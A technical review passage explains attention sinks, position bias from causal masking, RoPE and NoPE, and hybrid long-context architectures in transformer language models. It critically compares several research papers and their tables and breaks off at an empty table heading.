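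The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect model puts a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Those tokens' value vectors must then be close to zero. They can't cancel one another out instead, because the model must also output zero on very short sequences, where there is nothing to cancel with.

Because content varies continuously, this must happen to many possible tokens, including two that differ clearly in a single coordinate. If we put each one directly before a trigger, the two correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But both tokens have value vectors near zero, so the model's outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's value vector. If we choose a coordinate that doesn't lie along that direction, the model must be badly wrong about at least one of the sequences, which contradicts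 the assumption that it was nearly perfect.

For models with several layers, the result is much weaker. At least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the marker at some position other than the trigger, but the theorem doesn't identify which. In a model that Ran-Milo trained with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had almost no sink while others had strong ones. When Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with a function that turns negative scores into zero weights and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, the sinks disappeared and the model still solved the task. These experiments used sequences of only 16 tokens, but they support the idea that sinks form because softmax forces the weights to sum to 1.

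The head in the proof is active at the trigger, where it averages everything that came before. But each sequence has only one trigger, so an attention map averaged over all positions would show almost nothing except a sink.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head that behaves similarly, in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. The head does purely local work, but on most text it would appear to do nothing. Ran-Milo reproduces the maps of another head, in Llama-2-7B, which attends in varied patterns on computer code but attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text, so whether it counts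 as idle depends on which text the researcher tests.

### Attending to oneself

Ran-Milo's task requires the head to output zero when it has nothing to do, but real heads may not have to meet such a strict requirement. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) considers a looser one, in which a head only has to stop passing information between tokens. It can do this by having each token attend to itself, which appears as a diagonal line on an attention map.

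They first prove their own version of the necessity result. They object that Ran-Milo's proof assumes any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in a sequence can also occur right after the marker. Their version instead requires that the first token's value be zero, that the head be able to pass on every feature of the tokens, and that all token vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin. The last condition rules out cancellation, because no weighted average of vectors that all point to the same side can be zero. They checked this condition in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 7B and found that it holds in the middle layers.

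A head that attends only to the current token doesn't output zero, so this proof doesn't cover it. Such a head adds something computed from that token, much as a feed-forward network does. Súkeník and colleagues counted the heads that put at least 40 percent of their attention on the current token. These made up 6 percent of heads in GPT-2 medium and 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B. They made up only 0.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but so many of Llama's heads are sinks that this is still more than a tenth of its other heads.

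This affects the recent end of the text more than the start. Measures of attention to recent tokens normally include the current token, so they count a token's attention to itself as local aggregation, even though the head isn't combining any tokens.

Both patterns stop communication, but sinks are much more common. Súkeník and colleagues argue that this is because training usually penalises large weights, and sinks incur a smaller penalty. To produce a sink, a head only needs query and key matrices that make one token stand out. To make every token attend to itself, the matrices must distinguish each token from all the others. In their simplest example, where all token vectors are perpendicular, the penalty for a sink grows with the square root of the number of tokens, while the penalty for making every token attend to itself grows with the number itself. At 1,024 tokens, the second penalty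 is 32 times as large.

They also trained small single-layer models to copy the previous token at some positions and stay switched off at others. For texts longer than about 100 tokens, the cost of the self-attention solution grew almost in proportion to length, while the cost of the sink solution barely grew. The sink solution isn't always better, because when the current token's own update is useful, a sink head omits it and the feed-forward network must supply it at extra cost. The full cost comparison applies to position vectors added at the input, and extending it to RoPE is still an open problem. If the argument is right, the choice between a sink and self-attention depends partly on cost, and attention to the first or latest token can mean that a head is switched off.

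### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks differently, by their effect on the whole network. Attention layers average token vectors together, and after many layers the vectors become too similar to tell apart, a problem they call over-mixing. Attention to a first token with a small value vector adds little to the residual stream, so the tokens stay distinct.

To make this precise, they ask how much token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers changes when token $i$'s starting vector changes slightly, and derive an upper bound:

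$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_{L-1}} \bar{a}^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{a}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar{a}^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

The sum covers every route by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. Each $\bar{a}$ combines the attention weights of all heads for that step and adds a term for the residual stream when a token passes information to itself. $C$ is the most that any layer can magnify a change. A strong sink takes weight away from the routes between ordinary tokens, which lowers the bound. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, though changing a token would also change them.

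The researchers predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token, on average, more than 0.8 of their attention rises from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. They also trained small models on the same total amount of data but with texts of different lengths. Those trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts developed many more, although all reached similar accuracy.

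These results fit the theory, but the length result fits the budget argument equally well. A head trained on longer texts needs a higher sink score to have little effect on the output, so we would expect stronger sinks even if over-mixing were not a problem.

Their most direct test changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much more when they removed the opening marker. But removing the marker may also damage a model in other ways. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. That increase is large enough that the spreading in Gemma might be one symptom of a model that no longer works properly.

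Súkeník and colleagues tested over-mixing without removing any tokens. Their analysis shows that more even attention needn't make tokens more alike, because a head's value and output matrices can push them apart again. To test the effect in practice, they replaced each head's attention in trained models with an even split. In Llama-3-8B, the token vectors became considerably more alike. About half of the heads met a mathematical condition under which more even attention must increase similarity, and few met the condition under which it must decrease similarity. This is good evidence that over-mixing is a real danger, but weaker evidence that sinks exist to prevent it, since having each token attend to itself would also prevent it.

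If sinks limit how much a layer mixes information between tokens, a larger sink indicates less mixing. Barbero and colleagues suggest using sink size as a rough measure of a layer's activity, and by this measure the middle layers of Llama 3.1 are the most active. But sink size doesn't show what the mixing is for. Of two layers with equally weak sinks, one could be retrieving a fact from page 3 while the other combines neighbouring words.

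### How the causal mask favours early tokens

The explanations so far concern where each layer puts its attention weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, study what happens when many layers follow one another. (They are a different team from the Wu and Wang who identified retrieval heads.) From the second layer on, a token attends to vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens, rather than to the original words.

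In this example, a sequence has three tokens, and every layer splits attention evenly over the visible ones. The table shows how much of the third token's vector comes from each original token, if we ignore the residual stream and the changes that value matrices make.

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

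The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector takes in nothing from other tokens. Every later token mixes some of the first token's vector into its own in each layer, and the tokens that attend to it in the next layer pick up that share too. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of causal attention layers, with no position encoding, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as layers are added, whatever the words are.

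*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for even attention over a long text. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, its influence after $H$ layers has the density

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the density of influence is the same throughout the text, but with two or more it grows without limit towards the start. Integrating this density shows that the first 1 percent of the text has 1 percent of the influence after one layer, 6 percent after two and 68 percent after six.

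The paper presents this as the true origin of attention sinks, which goes too far. In the three-token example, the third token gives each token exactly a third of its attention in every layer, so a plot of those weights would show no sink, even though the first token's influence ends up dominating. The result concerns accumulated influence rather than attention weight, and it can't by itself explain why a single head gives the first token 80 percent of its attention.

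The difference is greatest with sliding windows. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token also comes to dominate there, but more slowly. With a window of 128 tokens, information from the first token needs eight layers to reach the thousandth. The thousandth token's attention weight on the first is zero in all eight layers, yet it still receives some of the first token's content. A layer that attends only to nearby tokens may therefore use information from distant ones that lower layers have moved closer.

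Real models keep more of each token's own content than this theory allows, because of the residual stream. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that the proof by Wu and colleagues covers attention-only networks. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. They then tested the networks with two identical items in different positions, and compared accuracy when the right answer was in the first position with accuracy when it was in the last. Without residual connections, deeper networks favoured the start more strongly. With residual connections and no position encoding, the first position's advantage over the last fell from 27 percentage points with two layers to 14 with six.

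### Why near tokens get more weight

Relative position encodings instead favor the latest tokens. The simplest is a decay mask, which subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance. If $m$ is 0.1, a token 50 places back gets less than 1 percent of the weight it would get at distance zero, all else being equal.

This makes every layer local, but the whole stack may not be. Wu and colleagues show that after $t+1$ layers, a token at distance $x$ has an influence roughly proportional to

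$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The exponential is the penalty for distance. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to cover that distance in $t+1$ steps, where a step may have length zero. There are many more ways to cover a longer distance, and up to a point this outweighs the penalty. A token's influence therefore peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m$ at 0.1 and 32 layers, that is nearly 300 tokens back, even though each layer attends most to the nearest tokens. This derivation also leaves out residual connections, so the exact number shouldn't be taken literally.

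Wu and colleagues prove a similar but much gentler decay for RoPE, under conditions that help to settle the disagreement over whether RoPE favours nearby tokens. They assume that a head uses only the pair of numbers that rotates most slowly, that the query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and that the pair rotates less than half a turn over the whole text. Under these conditions, the cosine of the angle between the rotated query and key always shrinks as the distance between tokens grows, but it need not when the conditions don't hold.

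Suppose the slowest pair rotates by 1/10,000 of a radian per token and contributes 10 to the score at distance zero. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the contribution falls by 0.05, which lowers the weight by about 5 percent. At 10,000 tokens, it falls by 4.6, and the weight drops to 1 percent of what it was. This would favour the nearest few thousand tokens over the rest, but it can't explain a heavy concentration on the last dozen. The contributions of faster-rotating pairs fall within fewer tokens, but they rise again as each pair completes a full turn. To favour only the nearest tokens, a head would have to learn to combine several pairs in the right way.

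Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that training data plays a large part in this. When the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, RoPE networks' scores on answers in the last place and in the middle differed by less than 2 points. When the answer in training was always first or last, a two-layer RoPE network scored 24 points higher on the last place than on the middle. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding, trained on the same data, learned to favour the first place but not the last, so the preference for the last place depended on RoPE as well as on the data.

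These are accuracy differences in tiny networks, so they don't directly measure attention weights. But ordinary language gives models a similar incentive, since nearby words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. Position encoding may not be the only architectural source of recency bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* describes other 2026 research in which normalisation, the rescaling of vectors between layers, made second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens.

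### Different circuits produce the same sink

None of these theories specifies how a particular model gives its first token such a high score. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query. If $x_i$ is the vector of the token that reads and $W_q$ is the head's query matrix, the score before scaling is

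$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q x_i)\cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The last term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so it raises or lowers token $j$'s score by the same amount for every later token. It is extremely large for the first token because the first feed-forward network gives the first position's vector huge values in a few coordinates, and the key matrices and the query bias are large in the same coordinates.

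The researchers then disrupted each part of the circuit and measured the average weight on the first token across 300 texts of 40 tokens each and most of the model's upper layers. The table lists the most informative results.

| Change to GPT-2 | Mean weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
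| Swap their unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, erasing the first word had almost no effect on the sink, but swapping the processed position signals moved it away from the first token. So the sink in this model depends on position and hardly at all on what the first word is.

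Llama models can't work this way, because they have neither a query bias nor position vectors. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that they identify the first token by a side effect of the causal mask. All other tokens average several value vectors, and averages of vectors that point in different directions are shorter than the originals. The first token has nothing to average with, so its attention output stays long. With a simplified model of the value vectors, each of length 1, Peng and colleagues derive the expected squared length of the output $c$:

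$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \beta^2 + (1-\beta^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j a_j^2\Big]$$

Here $a_j$ are the attention weights and $\beta$ measures how strongly all the value vectors point in a common direction. The sum of the squared weights is 1 for the first token, the largest possible value, and 1/64 when attention is split evenly over 64 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B without its opening marker, the measured length in the first layer falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 after 64 more tokens.

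The difference is modest, but the feed-forward networks in the first two layers amplify it. The first token ends up with a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the text is, and heads in all later layers can target it. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones was enough to make it a sink.

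Removing the opening marker made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B. From the third layer up, about 95 percent of heads still had a sink on whichever token was now first. In Mistral-7B, removing the marker reduced the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 87 percent to 2 percent. Peng and colleagues conclude that Mistral relies on the marker itself, and attribute this to training with sliding windows, in which later tokens can't attend directly to the start of the text.

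Mistral's loss fell slightly after the removal, from 2.44 to 2.39. This is weak evidence against the over-mixing theory, which implies that a model should do worse without a sink to limit mixing. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, and over-mixing should be worst in long texts. The measure also covers only the first position, so it would miss a sink that had moved elsewhere, perhaps to the first full stop, which is already a second sink in Mistral.

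Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Researchers therefore can't infer from a sink which mechanism produced it. They also can't assume that removing one mechanism would prevent sinks, since training may produce another from the available components.

### High attention at the ends without a sink

Position encoding can also create extra attention at the ends of a sequence that doesn't behave like a language model's sink. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It plans 50 actions at a time, and each action token can attend to all the others, earlier and later. Other researchers had noticed that the first and last action tokens draw extra attention and called them sinks.

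The two end tokens together receive 5.4 percent of the attention among action tokens, only slightly more than the 4.0 percent they would get under an even split. In the first layer, at an early stage of planning, they received 7.2 percent. When the researchers switched off RoPE's rotation there, this fell to exactly 4.0 percent. When they instead assigned the end positions to two middle tokens, the extra attention moved to those tokens, although no token's content had changed.

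In a deeper layer, the thirteenth of 18, the end tokens received about 16 percent at a middle stage of planning, and switching off the rotation in that layer barely changed this. The excess disappeared only when the researchers also removed the action tokens' rotation from all the earlier layers, which had evidently added information about position to the tokens' vectors. So if attention stays at the ends after an experimenter removes position encoding from one layer, that doesn't show that the attention responds to content.

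The end tokens also lack a sink's other features. Their value vectors have normal length, and they contribute more than average to the attention output. In 250 attempts at household tasks, hiding the two tokens or setting their values to zero changed the success rate by about 3 points, within the margin of error. Replacing their values with ones from a different scene lowered it by 3 to 7 points, while doing the same to two tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 28. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it never performs the last one.

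The marker at the start of the model's input is the token that does resemble a sink, since it gets a lot of attention and has a small value vector. Yet setting that vector to zero raised the success rate by 13 points in one set of runs and 6 in another, so even a small value can affect what a model does. All these results come from one version of one model. Another robot model, whose action tokens attend only backwards, doesn't concentrate attention at the ends.

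### How much of each end is a default

It helps to think of a score as roughly the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx b_j + r(i-j) + m_{ij}$$

Here $b_j$ is what token $j$ receives regardless of which token attends to it, $r$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens, and $m_{ij}$ reflects how well their content matches. Retrieval depends on the match, and so does any local aggregation that selects among nearby words. The division is only approximate because, as the robot model shows, position can affect the vectors from which a head computes a match.

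Nearly all of the first token's score comes from $b_j$. The GPT-2 and Llama circuits give this token a high score before any head compares the content of the text, and its share of attention also depends on the text's length. The usual size of a layer's sink is therefore a default that softmax attention encourages and the model learns in training. Models with other ways to silence a head, such as gated attention, can work without a sink. Changes in a head's sink share from one position to the next are more informative than the sink's usual size. If the share suddenly drops, some other token must have scored highly, as when a retrieval head attends to the needle.

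For recent tokens, the default is easiest to identify in a sliding-window layer, where the mask forces all attention into the window. A high recent share there is not evidence of anything the layer has learned. In a full-attention layer with RoPE, the built-in decay seems too gentle to explain a strong concentration on the last few tokens. Most of that concentration is probably learned, because nearby words are useful. Once we exclude the current token, the concentration is better evidence that a layer works locally than a large sink is that a layer is idle. Oskin's lift measure also removes most of $r$, leaving the match. But even a layer that attends only to nearby tokens may be collecting information that lower layers brought from far away.

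## Training comparisons that change position encoding

Researchers can estimate how much, if any, of a layer's attention to the start and end of a text comes from its position encoding by training the same model several times on the same data and varying only that encoding. They then compare where attention falls and how well each version finds information planted in a long text. The claim that NoPE layers retrieve information while RoPE layers combine local text comes from a comparison of this kind by Yang and colleagues.

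### Three encodings with the same training

Yang and colleagues first compared three models, each with eight billion parameters in 32 layers of 32 heads. They trained each model on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of 8,192-token and 65,536-token texts. One model used RoPE, another used no position encoding, and the third used RoPE with query-key normalisation (QK-Norm), which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the rotation. Designers like QK-Norm because it makes training more stable.

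| Encoding | Prediction error (validation loss) | General knowledge test (MMLU) | Needle score at 65,000 tokens, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 1.52 | 48.6 | 9.82 |
| RoPE with QK-Norm | 1.53 | 48.2 | 7.93 |
| NoPE | 1.58 | 47.6 | 9.03 |

QK-Norm barely affects ordinary performance but clearly hurts retrieval. It gives all query and key vectors the same length, so the model can't make one token stand out by lengthening its vector. With 128-dimensional keys, the scaled score can't exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learns to lengthen the vectors after normalization. That limit is just under 11.8, the score at which the token being retrieved would get half the attention among 128,000 irrelevant tokens.

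The measured entropy fits this explanation. At 8,000 tokens, the RoPE model's attention was as spread out as an even split over about 65 tokens, while the QK-Norm model's attention was equivalent to an even split over about 1,700 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the equivalent splits were over about 200 tokens for RoPE and 18,000 for QK-Norm. These conversions assume entropy in bits, because some reported values exceed the maximum for natural logarithms. The QK-Norm model also had a much weaker sink and put more attention on irrelevant text.

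The NoPE model put the most attention on the needle, followed by RoPE and then QK-Norm. QK-Norm was also the worst at retrieval, but RoPE retrieved better than NoPE despite attending less to the needle. Yang and colleagues consider the NoPE score decent for a generally weaker model. That is plausible, but it means a model can attend more to the needle and make less use of it.

### Alternating the layers

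Next they trained a hybrid, RNoPE, in which NoPE and RoPE layers alternate. They fine-tuned four copies with different values of the RoPE base, the constant that sets how fast the vectors rotate. With base $B$ and keys of length $d$, pair number $k$, counting from zero, turns by

$$\varphi_k = B^{-2k/d}$$

radians per token. A higher base slows every pair except the first. At a base of 10,000, the slowest pair completes a turn in about 54,000 tokens, and at 4 million it takes about 20 million tokens. Engineers usually raise the base when they adapt a RoPE model to longer texts, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their RoPE baseline at 2 million.

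The table gives attention mass at 32,000 tokens, measured from the question and answer at the end:

| Model | Layers | First ten tokens | Needle | Other context | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE baseline | All | 0.354 | 0.020 | 0.434 | 0.192 |
| Hybrid, base 10,000 | NoPE | 0.328 | 0.077 | 0.567 | 0.029 |
| | RoPE | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.681 | 0.314 |
| Hybrid, base 2 million | NoPE | 0.325 | 0.071 | 0.574 | 0.030 |
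| | RoPE | 0.111 | 0.005 | 0.623 | 0.261 |
| Hybrid, base 4 million | NoPE | 0.349 | 0.037 | 0.598 | 0.017 |
| | RoPE | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.677 | 0.223 |

In the hybrid with a RoPE base of 10,000, the NoPE layers put well over a hundred times as much attention on the needle as the RoPE layers do, while the RoPE layers put eleven times as much on the end of the context. Yang and colleagues inferred from this that the two kinds of layer do different jobs.

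Raising the base made the RoPE layers attend less to the end of the sequence and the NoPE layers attend less to the needle. The needle score at 128,000 tokens fell from 8.04 to 6.20, although a higher base usually helps pure RoPE models with long texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that RoPE layers with a longer reach bring in irrelevant text, which interferes with the matching in the NoPE layers.

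This suggests that cutting off the RoPE layers' access to distant text should help. They fine-tuned another copy at base 10,000 with a sliding window of 8,192 tokens in the RoPE layers, and the score rose to 9.56. The attention measurements therefore led them to a change that worked, which is not true of most readings of attention maps. It is harder to establish whether the change worked for the reason they gave.

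### Checking the inference against the tables

At 128,000 tokens, about twice the length of the longest fine-tuning texts, needle mass and needle score come apart.

| Model | Needle mass (NoPE layers only, in hybrids) | Needle score |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE baseline, base 2 million | 0.0010 | 7.40 |
| Hybrid, base 10,000 | 0.0444 | 8.04 |
| Hybrid, base 100,000 | 0.0419 | 7.46 |
| Hybrid, base 2 million | 0.0401 | 7.02 |
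| Hybrid, base 4 million | 0.0307 | 6.20 |
| Hybrid, base 10,000, with window | 0.0467 | 9.56 |

The fairest comparison is between the baseline and the hybrid with the same base, 2 million. The hybrid's NoPE layers put forty times as much attention on the needle, yet the hybrid scores slightly lower. The difference is too small to show that the baseline is better, but if attention on the needle were a good measure of retrieval, the hybrid should have scored clearly higher.

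The baseline's needle mass is an average over 1,024 heads. If one head put all its attention on the needle and the other 1,023 put none on it, the average would be about 0.001, which is what Yang and colleagues measured. One such head might be enough to produce the answer. They also measured attention only for needles near the middle of the text, while the score covers needles at many depths, so the baseline may have retrieved mainly needles nearer the ends.

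Among the four hybrids without a window, needle mass and score fall together. Adding the window raises the score by 1.5 points but needle mass only from 0.044 to 0.047, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than extra attention to the needle. The window restricts only the RoPE layers, which had put about 0.0001 of their attention on the needle. Such a low mass suggests that these layers had no part in retrieval, but restricting them improved it more than any other change in the table. In the windowed model's NoPE layers, the table gives the end a mass of 0.032 at 32,000 tokens, close to the 0.029 without a window, although Yang and colleagues describe these layers as having high mass on the end as well as the start.

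The evidence that the RoPE layers work locally is weaker than the evidence that the NoPE layers attend to the needle. At 32,000 tokens, the RoPE layers put 0.68 of their attention on the "other context" segment, which covers everything from the eleventh token to the start of the question except the needle. Yang and colleagues don't divide this segment by distance, so the 0.68 is consistent both with local layers that attend mostly to the last few hundred tokens and with layers that average over the whole document.

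Describing the layer as "local" therefore depends on the 0.31 that goes to the end segment. That segment contains the question, which is relevant as well as recent. A layer might attend to the question because it specifies what information is needed. Putting the question at the start of the text would separate recency from relevance.

The window experiment provides some indirect support for local aggregation, because the hybrid did better when its RoPE layers could attend only to the last 8,192 tokens. At least after fine-tuning, those layers didn't need earlier tokens. But 8,192 tokens is about 6,000 words, far more than the few neighbouring tokens that local aggregation usually refers to.

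Yang and colleagues also say that the hybrid's RoPE layers have a much stronger recency bias than the baseline, with 0.31 of attention on the end compared with 0.19. Most of this difference is due to the sink, because the baseline puts 0.35 on the first ten tokens and the hybrid's RoPE layers put almost nothing there. If we exclude those tokens and rescale the rest to 1, the end gets 0.30 in the baseline and 0.32 in the hybrid's RoPE layers. At 128,000 tokens the figures are 0.27 and 0.28. Alternating the layers removed the RoPE layers' sink but hardly changed the end's share of their remaining attention. The hybrid's RoPE and NoPE layers still differ after this correction, as the NoPE layers give the end only 0.04.

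The sink's absence also depends on context length. At 8,000 tokens, the same RoPE layers put 0.13 of their attention on the first ten tokens. Rotation may be part of the reason. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by about 50 degrees over 8,000 tokens and by more than half a turn over 32,000, so a key that points roughly towards the query at the shorter distance points away from it at the longer one. But rotation can't be the whole explanation, because with a base of 100,000 the same pair turns by only about 20 degrees over 32,000 tokens, and the first ten tokens still get just 0.02 of the attention.

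### The architecture that followed

In their final design, Yang and colleagues place three RoPE layers with a 4,096-token window before each full-attention NoPE layer. They also tried one and seven windowed layers per NoPE layer, but found that three gave the best balance of quality and efficiency. They trained this hybrid and a RoPE baseline on five trillion tokens, lengthening the texts to 128,000 tokens towards the end. During training, they raised the baseline's RoPE base to 8 million and left the hybrid's unchanged.

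Both models found nearly every needle at 128,000 tokens. At 256,000, the hybrid scored 9.97 and the baseline 8.25. RULER, a harder collection of tests, adds multiple needles and questions about long documents, and shows a difference earlier:

| RULER test | Model | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | RoPE baseline | 96.6 | 95.1 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 57.1 |
| | Hybrid | 96.1 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 74.8 |
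| Question answering | RoPE baseline | 53.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| | Hybrid | 55.5 | 55.5 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 42.5 |

The hybrid's results on short texts were about as good as the baseline's, and it trained nearly twice as fast on 128,000-token texts.

The result is strong evidence for the architecture but weaker evidence for the division of labour, because the two models differ in the encoding of a quarter of the layers, the attention span of the other three quarters, and the RoPE base. A simpler explanation for the hybrid's lead at 256,000 tokens is that the baseline has to handle distances absent from its training, while the hybrid's RoPE layers never handle a distance above 4,096. That difference would help the hybrid even if NoPE layers were not especially good at retrieval.

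Other groups have had success with similar mixtures. *SWAN* (Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues, 2025) alternates NoPE layers with sliding-window RoPE layers and rescales attention scores at inference. The model works on texts much longer than its training texts without any long-context training, and a little further training converts existing models to the design. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) combines NoPE with ALiBi, a kind of decay mask. On synthetic recall tasks, the combination helped every attention method tested handle longer sequences. The benefit of mixing in NoPE therefore doesn't depend on pairing it with RoPE.

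Large commercial models have moved in the same direction. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* traces the change in hybrids' full-attention layers from RoPE in Gemma 2, through a version in Qwen3-Next that rotates only some of the pairs, to NoPE in Kimi K3. Liu and colleagues also list Jamba among the models without position encoding in these layers. Jamba's developers combined full attention with recurrent layers before Yang and colleagues published their attention measurements, so designers had reasons to drop RoPE that didn't depend on the division of labour. The local layers also need less computation, which is enough to explain their popularity.

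### The division in smaller hybrids

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the division with different measures and much smaller models. The main models have 376 or 776 million parameters and were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Many of the models have both NoPE and RoPE heads in every layer, so depth can't explain a difference between the two kinds of head.

They took three measurements for each head. The first is the top-$k$ hit rate on a needle test, measured from the question at the end. The two kinds of head differed most on this at $k = 64$. The second is entropy on book text, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. The third is a retrieval score from DuoAttention, a method that separates retrieval heads from streaming heads by whether a head needs distant tokens in addition to the first and latest ones.

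Compared with RoPE heads, NoPE heads had higher hit rates and higher entropy, meaning their attention was more spread out. More of them were retrieval heads and fewer were streaming heads. This agrees with the direction of Yang and colleagues' result. The hit rate also provides information that average mass can't, because a high hit rate requires needle tokens to rank among a head's largest weights.

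But the NoPE heads vary widely. Liu and colleagues plotted each head by its entropy and hit rate, and the NoPE heads formed a band from high hit rates at moderate entropy to low hit rates at high entropy. Some of these heads find the needle, while others spread their attention widely and miss it. A layer's average needle mass combines both kinds of head.

The roles of RoPE and NoPE heads also change with their proportions in the model. When NoPE heads made up a larger share, the RoPE heads moved towards low entropy and low hit rates. The NoPE heads then had the high hit rates, but their range also extended further into diffuse attention, where heads miss the needle. So a head's encoding alone doesn't determine its function. RoPE heads do more of the locating when there are few NoPE heads, and they do all of it in a pure RoPE model such as Yang and colleagues' baseline, which found nearly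 every needle at 65,000 tokens.

Models with three RoPE heads for every NoPE head usually performed best. Liu and colleagues infer that a few NoPE heads roughly locate information while the position-biased majority reduces noise. Neither hit rate nor entropy measures noise reduction directly, so the evidence for it comes more from the noise experiment, in which disturbing the position-biased heads did more harm.

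The same ranking appeared in all four tested arrangements of hybrids that alternate whole layers. Upper layers had higher hit rates and higher entropy than lower ones in both kinds of attention, so depth also affects these measures.

### Attention weights for layers without a softmax

Many hybrids use linear attention for their local layers, and these layers have no attention weights in the usual sense. Their scores can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Liu and colleagues found a substitute by asking what an attention weight does. In softmax attention, a small change in token $s$'s value vector changes the output at token $t$ by that amount times $a_{ts}$. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the value, is therefore

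$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s} = a_{ts} I, \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s}\right\|_2 = a_{ts}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The same derivative exists for linear attention, so we can define its weights as

$$\hat a_{ts} = \frac{\left\|\partial o_t/\partial v_s\right\|_2}{\sum_{r \le t}\left\|\partial o_t/\partial v_r\right\|_2}$$

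For softmax attention, this gives the ordinary weights. Liu and colleagues could have applied a softmax to the linear scores instead, but the resulting weights would have described a computation the layer doesn't perform.

They used this measure on two kinds of linear attention that gradually forget older tokens, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Like RoPE heads, both had low hit rates, but their entropy was somewhat higher. Their normalised entropy also fell as texts grew longer, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that attention becomes more concentrated. But normalised entropy can fall without any such change, because the maximum entropy rises with length. A head that always spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens would have a normalised entropy of 0.56 at 4,000 tokens and 0.44 at 32,000. The fall shows only that attention doesn't spread out in step with the length of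 the text.

Dividing by the total also hides a difference between the two kinds of attention. A softmax head's weights always sum to 1, but a linear layer can take in very little from every token. After the division, the linear layer's weights also sum to 1, so a layer that takes in almost nothing would look as active as any other. The measure is useful for comparing which tokens a linear layer takes information from, but not for measuring how much it takes in total.

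### The opposite order in *RePo*

*RePo* applied Yang and colleagues' measure to another model and found that NoPE put less attention on the needle than RoPE. Its experiments start from OLMo-2 1B, which had already trained on four trillion tokens with RoPE, and train each version on 50 billion more. One version keeps RoPE, and another drops it when this additional training begins. In the paper's new method, a small network assigns each token a position based on its vector. The position can be any number and can differ between heads. RoPE then rotates the queries and keys according to these assigned positions, so attention depends on the difference between them rather than on the distance between tokens in the text.

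| Version | Mass per needle token | Mass per question token | Mass per other token | Average accuracy on needle tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
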